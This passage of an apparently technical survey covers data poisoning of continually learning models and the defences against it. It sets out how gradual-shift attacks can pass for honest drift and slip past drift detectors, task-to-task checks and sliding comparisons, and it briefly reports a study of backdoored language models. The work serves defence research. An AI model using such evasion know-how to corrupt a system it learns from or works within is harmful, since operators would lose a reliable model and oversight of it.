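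Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when it appears close to collapse. They average the network's raw outputs over a batch, convert the result into probabilities p̂_c, and compute the concentration

C = Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c.

With ten classes, C is −2.30 if the average prediction is spread evenly across all ten, −0.69 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it falls entirely on one. When C exceeds its moving average, the system restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It restores more layers when the excess is larger. On the hard level of CCC, the full method raised accuracy by 44% relative to the best earlier method.

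This rule works as a drift detector on the model's outputs. It was tested on slow drift, but not against an attacker. It would probably react little to an attack that keeps the mix of predicted labels normal, as Nguyen and Nguyen's nearly does. An attacker could probably also raise C by sending many unmodified images of a single class, even though the model is working correctly. The system would then discard useful knowledge, so here too an attacker could do damage by triggering a false alarm.

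### Poisoning one task in a sequence

Other researchers study networks that learn tasks one after another, for example by adding new categories of image every few months. The main difficulty is forgetting, because training on new data overwrites what the network knew. Many methods prevent this by limiting how much each new task can change the network, but an attacker can try to defeat that protection.

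*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attacks. In most of them, the attacker could alter several tasks or inspect the network during training. An attack by Kang and colleagues in 2023 needed neither ability. In that attack, a second network generated imitations of old examples for the targeted model to train on later. The attacker added a pattern that affected the label, but the second network failed to reproduce the pattern, so training on the imitations increased later forgetting.

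Pawlak and colleagues restricted the attacker further, giving it access only to the data of one task and no knowledge of the network or the other tasks. The attacker applied a standard image corruption, such as blur, and left the labels correct. The victim models could not store old examples. One of their training methods, learning without forgetting (LwF), is designed to preserve the network's earlier outputs while training it on the new task.

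In one experiment, the network learned ten categories in five tasks of two categories each, and the attacker corrupted the third task. The table shows LwF's accuracy in percent after all five:

| Data in the third task | First two tasks | Third task | Last two tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| Both categories corrupted | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| One category corrupted | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

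Corrupting one of a task's two categories did far more harm to the other tasks than corrupting both. If only one is blurred, the network can tell the two apart by the blur without learning what the objects look like. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that this shortcut also hampers later learning. When they trained a network on all ten categories together, the same corruption ruined accuracy on the poisoned categories but left the others unharmed, because the network kept training on clean examples of those others.

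The damage varied a good deal with the method. On a harder problem with 100 categories in six tasks, poisoning half of one task's categories lowered LwF's overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%. The accuracy of elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, fell only from 33.9% to 31.8%. This method already forgot much more than LwF without an attack, so the attack had less accuracy to remove.

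In the 100-category experiment, the corrupted images made up 5% of all the training data but half of the data in their task. Poisoning 4% was much less effective. As with a burst of points sent to a centroid detector, the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data the model is learning from at the time. When Pawlak and colleagues increased the protection of old knowledge tenfold, the harm to later tasks shrank, but the harm to earlier tasks more than doubled.

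Methods that store old examples suffered less because they mix clean data from earlier tasks into the poisoned one. Pawlak and colleagues caution that this advantage is partly artificial. With only one poisoned task, every example stored before it is clean. An operator facing a longer attack could not assume this.

### Checking a task after training

The attack on a single task was abrupt, but one common check still missed it. An operator would normally hold back some of the new data and measure the network's accuracy on it. If the attacker supplied the whole task, the held-back images are corrupted in the same way, so the network scores reasonably well on them. It scores much worse on clean images, but the operator can't see that score. The check fails because the test data also comes from the attacker, regardless of how quickly the data changes.

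Pawlak and colleagues therefore built a detector that monitors the network itself. It feeds a task's data through the network before and after training on that task, and measures how quickly the change in internal activity grows from layer to layer. If the change grows faster than it did for an early task that the operator trusts, the system restores the parameters it saved before the task.

In a test where 8% of the tasks were poisoned, the detector caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted every category and 60% of those that corrupted half. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time. These figures imply that the detector also rejected about 7% of clean tasks in the first case and 12% in the second, so about half of its alarms in the first case and more than two thirds in the second would be false.

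Nobody has tested this detector against poison spread over many tasks, the kind of repeated attack that Hu and Duan's theorem covers. It would share a weakness with the old filters for network coordinates, which measured how far a computer had moved since its last report. The detector's threshold is fixed, but it measures only the change during one task, so mild corruption might stay below the threshold in every task. Pawlak and colleagues found that the mildest corruption they tested did almost no harm to the other tasks when the attacker used it once, but they did not measure the effect of repeating it in every task.

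## Telling an attack from honest change, and limiting the damage

Joint guidance on AI data security from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025) covers both poisoned data and drift. According to CPO Magazine, it advises operators to recognise drift by a slow decline in accuracy and poisoning by sharp spikes in problems. A gradual-shift attack produces a slow decline, so an operator who follows this advice would mistake it for drift. Arguably, no rule based on the data alone could do better.

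### The argument that detection must fail

The argument has three premises:

1. A useful learner has to follow honest drift.
2. An attacker can produce data that look exactly like honest drift.
3. The detector sees only the data.

If all three hold, no detector can separate an attack from honest drift. Korycki and Krawczyk describe the same dilemma. A learner that treats every new distribution as corrupted can't adapt, and examples that look hostile today may be normal after a real drift.

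A standard inequality makes the conclusion exact. Let P be the distribution of everything the detector sees during some honest drift, and Q the distribution of what it sees during the attack. For any rule that decides when to raise an alarm,

|Pr_Q(alarm) − Pr_P(alarm)| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If the attacker imitates honest drift perfectly, the distance is zero and the detector raises an alarm equally often in both cases. If the distance is 0.1 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector has at most a 15% chance of catching the attack.

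If P and Q are identical, the learner also ends up with the same model on average in both cases. So if the correct value of a parameter differs by Δ between the cases, the learner's average error must be at least Δ/2 in one of them.

An experiment in *Online AutoML* (2026) shows that an ordinary drift alarm reveals little about its cause. The experiment poisoned the data of models that protect networks of connected devices, and checked whether alarms from the EDDM detector fell on poisoned samples. None did when the attacker flipped labels. When the attacker injected noise at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned sample for one model, and one of two for a version trained to resist attacks. These counts are weak evidence about whether EDDM detected the attacks, because an alarm often comes after a delay and can then fall on a clean sample. The experiment also kept poisoning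 rates fixed instead of raising them slowly.

### How far honest drift goes

A learner needs to follow drift only as far as honest data actually drift, so the argument would fail if honest data never changed. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any effective poisoning of a dataset leaves a detectable statistical trace, whatever method or computing power the attacker uses. The paper's test is guaranteed to do better than guessing. But the proof assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Drifting data are not exchangeable, because their distribution depends on when they arrive. The proof therefore doesn't refute the argument as it applies to continual learners.

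An operator may expect some honest drift and know roughly how much. *USAD* (2026), which looks for adversarial noise in batches of images, suggests testing whether a difference exceeds an acceptable range, not whether there is any difference at all. In one experiment, the honest shift was a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Two versions of the test flagged fewer than 10% of the honest batches and every batch with adversarial noise. With false alarms limited to 1%, they still caught almost all the attacks.

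Those were abrupt evasion attacks. A gradual-shift attacker could stay within the acceptable range without raising an alarm. The range still helps, because it limits how far the attacker can move the data. Newton's checks on network coordinates work well because honest route changes should barely move the centre of the map, so the acceptable range can be narrow.

### How well an attacker can imitate it

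An attacker who supplies only part of the data can't imitate every honest drift. With a share ν, the attacker can turn the honest distribution H into a new distribution P′ only if

P′(E) ≥ (1 − ν)H(E) for every event E,

because the honest data keep arriving. Suppose that 90% of a shop's customers pay by card and 10% by phone, and that an honest change in habits would reduce card payments to 40%. An attacker who controls 5% of the transactions can reduce the share of card payments only to 85.5%. To imitate the whole change, they would need about 56% of the transactions.

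Many targeted attacks need much less. In the earlier spam example, the attacker gained control of how the filter treated one kind of advertisement with 1.2% of all feedback. A legitimate new product could cause a change just as small, so this limit offers little protection against a narrow attack.

How easily a detector can tell an attack from honest change also depends on the kind of data. In one malware dataset, Yang and colleagues describe each program by 2,381 features, but assume that an attacker can change only 17 of them without breaking the file, and can only increase their values. Legitimate software can drift in all the others, so a detector could look for drift confined to the 17, though an attacker might get around this by uploading a careful selection of genuine programs.

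Sethi and Kantardzic point out that adversarial drift, unlike honest drift, depends on the deployed model. An operator could therefore be more suspicious of a shift toward a weakness of the deployed model than of one that affects several independently built models alike. This is only a clue, because honest drift can also happen to move in a harmful direction.

### What the operator knows besides the data

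The third premise is the easiest to change, because an operator can collect evidence that is not in the examples. The six agencies recommend recording where all data came from in a signed log to which users can only add entries. The operator could then check whether a shift appears in data from all sources or only from a group of new accounts. If customers really are changing how they pay, the shift should also appear among long-standing customers, whose behaviour an attacker would find hard to control.

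A signature shows where a reading came from, but not whether it is true. In the experiment with a cooling fan, sound made the vibration sensor itself produce false readings, which would have carried a valid signature. Human inspection can help but covers little of the data. Yang and colleagues assume that analysts can label the selected programs correctly but can't examine each one closely enough to notice subtle changes.

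The argument therefore holds only when an honest explanation fits all the evidence the operator has, including logs and inspections. Even then, the operator can't tell from it how much harm the attack can do.

### What Hu and Duan prove

Hu and Duan study that question for a learner that receives a sequence of T tasks. After task t, it chooses the parameters w that minimise

(average error on task t) + ½‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_{H_t},

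where the matrix H_t sets how strongly the learner resists moving away from its previous parameters in each direction. They call such learners regularization-based and classify attacks on them by three properties:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number.
- **Size.** The average squared size of the change to a poisoned task can be at most M. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
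- **Shift.** A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

| Attack | Does the learner converge to the best model? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, bounded or unbounded | No guarantee is possible in general |
| Frequent, unbounded and non-shifted | No guarantee is possible in general |
| Infrequent and unbounded, shifted or not | Yes, with a check between tasks |
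| Frequent, bounded and non-shifted | Yes, in the setting they analyse |

A gradual-shift attack that poisons a steady proportion of the tasks belongs in the first row. To prove that result, Hu and Duan use a learner that estimates a single number w* from one observation per task. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every observation. The update is

w_t = c_t w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(y_t + Δ),

where y_t is the honest observation, which equals w* on average, and c_t is the weight on the old estimate. If m_t is the average error after task t, then

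m_T = Δ + (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_T)(m_0 − Δ).

The product in brackets is the fraction of the starting estimate that remains after T tasks. Suppose that the true value is 10, the learner starts at 0 and Δ = 1. If the product shrinks to zero, the learner settles at 11. If the product levels off at 0.5, the learner ends at 5.5 with the attack and 5 without it. The learner can reduce the effect of the attacker's constant shift only by also keeping part of its initial error.

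The theorem shows only that such bad cases exist, and it covers only learners with this kind of update. A learner that stored a separate estimate from each task and used the median would be hard to mislead by poisoning a few percent of the tasks. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, which is the simplest way to poison a fixed proportion.

In Hu and Duan's proof, the learner fails because it never sees clean data, so a true value of 11 without an attack would look the same as a true value of 10 with one. Hu and Duan attribute the result to poisoned data becoming indistinguishable from a legitimate change of task, but their proof doesn't need honest drift, because the honest tasks all have the same distribution.

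### Failing to converge with limited harm

The theorem is compatible with the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) on the displacement of a centroid detector. In the example, a learner that forgets its starting estimate never reaches the true value but settles only 1 away from it. If the attacker poisoned a random 5% of the tasks and the learner gave each task the same weight in its update, the average error would settle at 0.05.

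When the attacker controls the same share of the data, a centroid detector settles at about 0.053 radii. This is slightly higher because the attacker places each point one radius beyond the current average instead of at a fixed distance from the truth. Neither learner converges or moves far. Whether the shift matters depends on the attacker's target. The nearest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's experiments lay 0.058 radii outside the accepted region, slightly farther than the detector shifts on average.

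Hu and Duan's definition of "bounded" allows M to grow with the number of tasks, T. An attack counts as bounded even if the shift grows as T to the power 0.4, which is about 6 for 100 tasks and 40 for 10,000. The harm stays limited only if something keeps each poisoned example within a fixed distance of the truth.

### A check between neighbouring tasks

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a task-to-task check. A large update is ambiguous by itself, because it can come from a poisoned task pulling a good model away or a clean task pulling a poisoned model back. Their score combines the last two updates so that the influence of all earlier tasks cancels.

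The one-number learner shows how this works. Let z_t be the observation it receives, with any poison included, and let u_t = w_t − w_{t−1} be its update. If c is constant, then

(u_t − c·u_{t−1}) / (1 − c) = z_t − z_{t−1}.

The score is therefore proportional to the difference between two neighbouring tasks. If the score exceeds a set multiple of its recent average, the system discards the last two models and restores the one before them.

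Hu and Duan tested the check on image classifiers that learned 100 tasks, ten of which they had poisoned at random. The check caught every attack, both in a network trained from scratch and in one where only the last layer learned. In the second network, discarding the flagged tasks left accuracy comparable to that without an attack. Without the check, that network's accuracy showed little sign of the poisoning, so an operator watching only accuracy could have missed it.

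They also prove that for a linear learner whose attacker changes only labels, the squared error is at most on the order of K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. With ten poisoned tasks, this bound falls as T grows. If the attacker instead poisons a fixed proportion of tasks, the bound grows with T and no longer guarantees a small error.

A slow attack would also evade the check. If the attacker raises the shift by 0.01 with each task, neighbouring tasks differ by only 0.01, but after 500 tasks the shift reaches 5. The check can't reveal this total because its reference moves along with the tasks. Hu and Duan don't propose the check for frequent attacks, where the system would end up rejecting nearly every task.

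### Test data that the stream cannot change

A trusted test set measures the total damage, however slowly it accumulated. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, draws on experience with Gmail's spam filter to recommend a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. A retrained model must classify this dataset accurately before the operator deploys it.

Bursztein reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". These are clearer evidence of deliberate poisoning than the strange messages in Nelson's thesis. But they were large campaigns, so they give little indication of how often anyone tries a slow one, which would be harder to notice.

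A test set can reveal damage only to the kinds of input it contains. If the attacker's target makes up a fraction q of the data, a random test set needs about 3/q examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. For a target that makes up one message in 10,000, that is 30,000 labelled messages. An operator can use a smaller test set by deliberately adding known threats, as Bursztein suggests, but has to guess what an attacker will target.

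The test set also goes out of date. If the operator refreshes it with examples and labels from the stream, the attacker can gradually influence the test as well as the model. New test data therefore has to come from a source the attacker can't reach, and someone has to keep paying to collect and label it.

General benchmarks may miss a narrow change caused by an attack. *SilentCall* (2026) examined language models with a hidden backdoor that affects how they use software tools. On one benchmark, a poisoned model scored 7.7 percentage points below a model fine-tuned on clean data, the largest such gap, but clean fine-tuning alone changed scores on other benchmarks by similar amounts. On another benchmark, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones. This evidence is limited because the attack was not gradual and the comparison used only one clean fine-tuned model per model family.

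O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes another method, Reject on Negative Impact, which removes any training examples that lower the model's test accuracy. This suits attacks in which a few examples do visible harm. In a gradual-shift attack, the effect of each example may be too small to measure, so the filter would have to test many examples together.

### A fixed reference beside a sliding one

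Bursztein also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic. This catches a sudden change but, like other checks against a sliding reference, can miss a gradual one. If the operator allows 2% of decisions to change each week, an attacker who changes 0.5% a week could alter 26% of them in a year without exceeding the limit. Comparing the new model with one saved at the start of the year would reveal the total change.

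The sliding and fixed comparisons are useful for different purposes, and an operator could use both, much as a drift detector can combine window schemes to catch changes that a single scheme would miss. The sliding comparison could control routine updates, and the fixed one could trigger an investigation. This takes staff time, because someone has to investigate the alarms that legitimate drift sets off.

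### Caps on each source

The operator can limit the attacker's share by restricting how much any one source contributes. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each additional example from the same user less weight. To stop short bursts, the operator should apply the cap over a period no longer than the learner's memory.

A cap on how much each account can contribute forces an attacker to use many accounts. Reaching the farthest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's test takes about 1,790 attacker accounts for every 10,000 honest ones if every account contributes equally. If honest users send only a fifth of what the cap allows while the attacker's accounts send the maximum, about 358 are enough.

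Caps therefore make accounts more valuable. Bursztein says the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason black markets exist for accounts and internet addresses. Caps also can't stop a crowd of real people, because no participant needs to send many ratings. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in app stores.

A strict cap on each contributor's influence also limits honest contributors. A security company that supplies thousands of useful malware samples, for example, would lose most of its influence. Exempting the company would restore that influence but make it a more attractive target for attackers.

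### A cap on total movement

Another defence limits how far the model can move from a saved copy. After each update, the system measures the distance between the current parameters and the saved ones. If the distance exceeds a limit R, the system moves the parameters back to the nearest point within the limit. This works no matter how patient the attacker is or how much of the data they control.

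For example, suppose a centroid detector monitors one pressure reading at a plant. Its average starts at 0, and it accepts readings within 1 of that average. The attacker wants it to accept a reading of 1.5, so the average has to reach 0.5. If the attacker controls all the data and the memory is 100 points, this takes 50 points. If the average's movement is capped at R = 0.3, the average stops after 30 points and the detector never accepts a reading above 1.3. The attack fails, although the detector now accepts readings between 1 and 1.3 that it originally rejected.

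Now suppose there is no attacker, but a pump wears out and the centre of the honest readings rises by 0.01 a day. The readings follow a bell curve around that centre with a standard deviation of 0.4. A detector without a cap, and with a short memory, would keep up and reject about 1.2% of them throughout. The capped detector falls behind after day 30:

| Day | Centre of honest readings | Capped average | Honest readings rejected |
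|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 69% |

By day 150, normal readings centre on 1.5, the value the cap was meant to keep out. No other fixed cap solves the problem, because R must be below 0.5 to stop the attack and the honest centre passes 0.5 on day 50. Hu and Duan's formula reflects the same conflict, since a learner that can't move far from its starting point also keeps its starting error.

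The operator can save a new reference copy after an inspection, which lets the average move another 0.3. If the inspector only confirms that recent readings look normal, one renewal would let the attacker reach 0.6 and succeed. The inspector needs independent evidence, such as a measurement of the pump itself. The cap determines how often someone has to make that measurement, which is every 30 days at this rate of wear.

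### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier model after the operator discovers an attack, but it works only if the operator still has a copy from before the attack began. Hu and Duan's check keeps only the three latest models, which suits an attack that it detects immediately. If someone poisons a model for 50 weeks and the operator keeps only the latest three weekly copies, all three are poisoned. Keeping older copies on a fixed schedule would help, and so would keeping a record of the data, from which the operator could retrain without the suspect source.

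Keeping more than the model's parameters can take a lot of storage. Hu and Duan's check also stores matrices that describe how strongly the learner resists each change and how the error depends on the parameters. For p parameters, it needs 3p² + 2p numbers, or about three million for a model with 1,000 parameters and three trillion for one with a million. Hu and Duan suggest approximations that reduce this to a small multiple of p.

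Every rollback also discards what the model learned from honest data. In the task-to-task check, each alarm removes two tasks' worth of training, so ten isolated attacks remove about twenty tasks' worth. A false alarm removes just as much, and an attacker who wants to keep the model outdated could try to trigger repeated rollbacks. The scheduled resets in test-time adaptation also discard honest learning, but they don't depend on an alarm.

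### Longer memory

A longer memory gives the operator more time to respond. Suppose a centroid detector receives 10,000 points a day, 5% of them from an attacker. The attacker gets halfway to the ceiling in less than two hours if the detector's memory is 1,000 points, but needs about a week if it is 100,000, which is long enough for a weekly inspection to be useful.

A longer memory leaves the ceiling unchanged but makes the detector lag further behind honest drift. If the centre of the honest data moves by 0.01 radii a day, the detector with the longer memory stays about 0.1 radii behind, compared with 0.001 for the one with the shorter memory.

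### Certifying a limit on the harm

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) applies to one simple detector. Bose and colleagues give a general method for calculating a limit on the harm, which they call a certificate. They assume that each incoming point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε and otherwise from an honest distribution that never changes. The attacker can choose each point using the current parameters θ and everything that happened before, but every point must lie in a known set, such as all vectors of length 1 or less.

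Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done by parameters θ, and θ′ the parameters after the next update. The method chooses a function λ and finds a number C such that

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ C

for every possible θ and every point the attacker could send. If we add up this inequality over many updates, the λ terms cancel on average except for the first and the last. The average harm in the long run therefore can't exceed C, whatever the attacker does. Different choices of λ give different limits, and the operator can use the lowest.

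For example, suppose a running average is updated by θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, the honest points average zero, and the attacker's points are at most R. If the harm is the displacement θ, we can choose λ(θ) = θ/η. The left side of the inequality then equals ε times the attacker's point, so C = εR. With 5% of the points, the attacker can't hold the average more than 0.05R from the truth in the long run. This agrees with the figure for Hu and Duan's one-number learner. Bose and colleagues instead measure harm by the squared error and use a computer to find the best quadratic λ.

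For a linear classifier with two classes, they also penalize large parameters by (σ/2)‖θ‖². If the learner starts within 1/σ of zero, this penalty keeps it within that distance, so it limits movement around zero instead of around a saved model. They tried σ from 0.003 to 0.06, which corresponds to distances from about 333 down to 17. A stronger penalty can improve the certificate but may also make the classifier less accurate on clean data.

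To balance the two, Bose and colleagues chose the settings on related problems before the stream began. For a classifier that had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they used several other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They then simulated attackers who controlled 1% to 5% of the data on three collections of images. Two kinds of attack adjusted each point to the model's current parameters, and a third flipped labels. The measured harm always stayed below the certified limit. Poorly chosen settings left the classifier much more vulnerable.

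They applied the same method to a model that learns from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. The model was linear and used features from a fixed language model, so the certificate doesn't cover a large neural network whose parameters all change.

The certificates cover slow attacks because they hold for every strategy that meets the assumptions. The experiments didn't include a deliberately slow attack or a drift detector. The assumptions exclude honest drift, which would change the distribution used in the calculation, and attackers who save up examples for a quiet period, who would exceed the fixed share ε. The certificates limit the average harm over a long run, so an attacker who needs the model to fail only once could still benefit from a brief, larger deviation.
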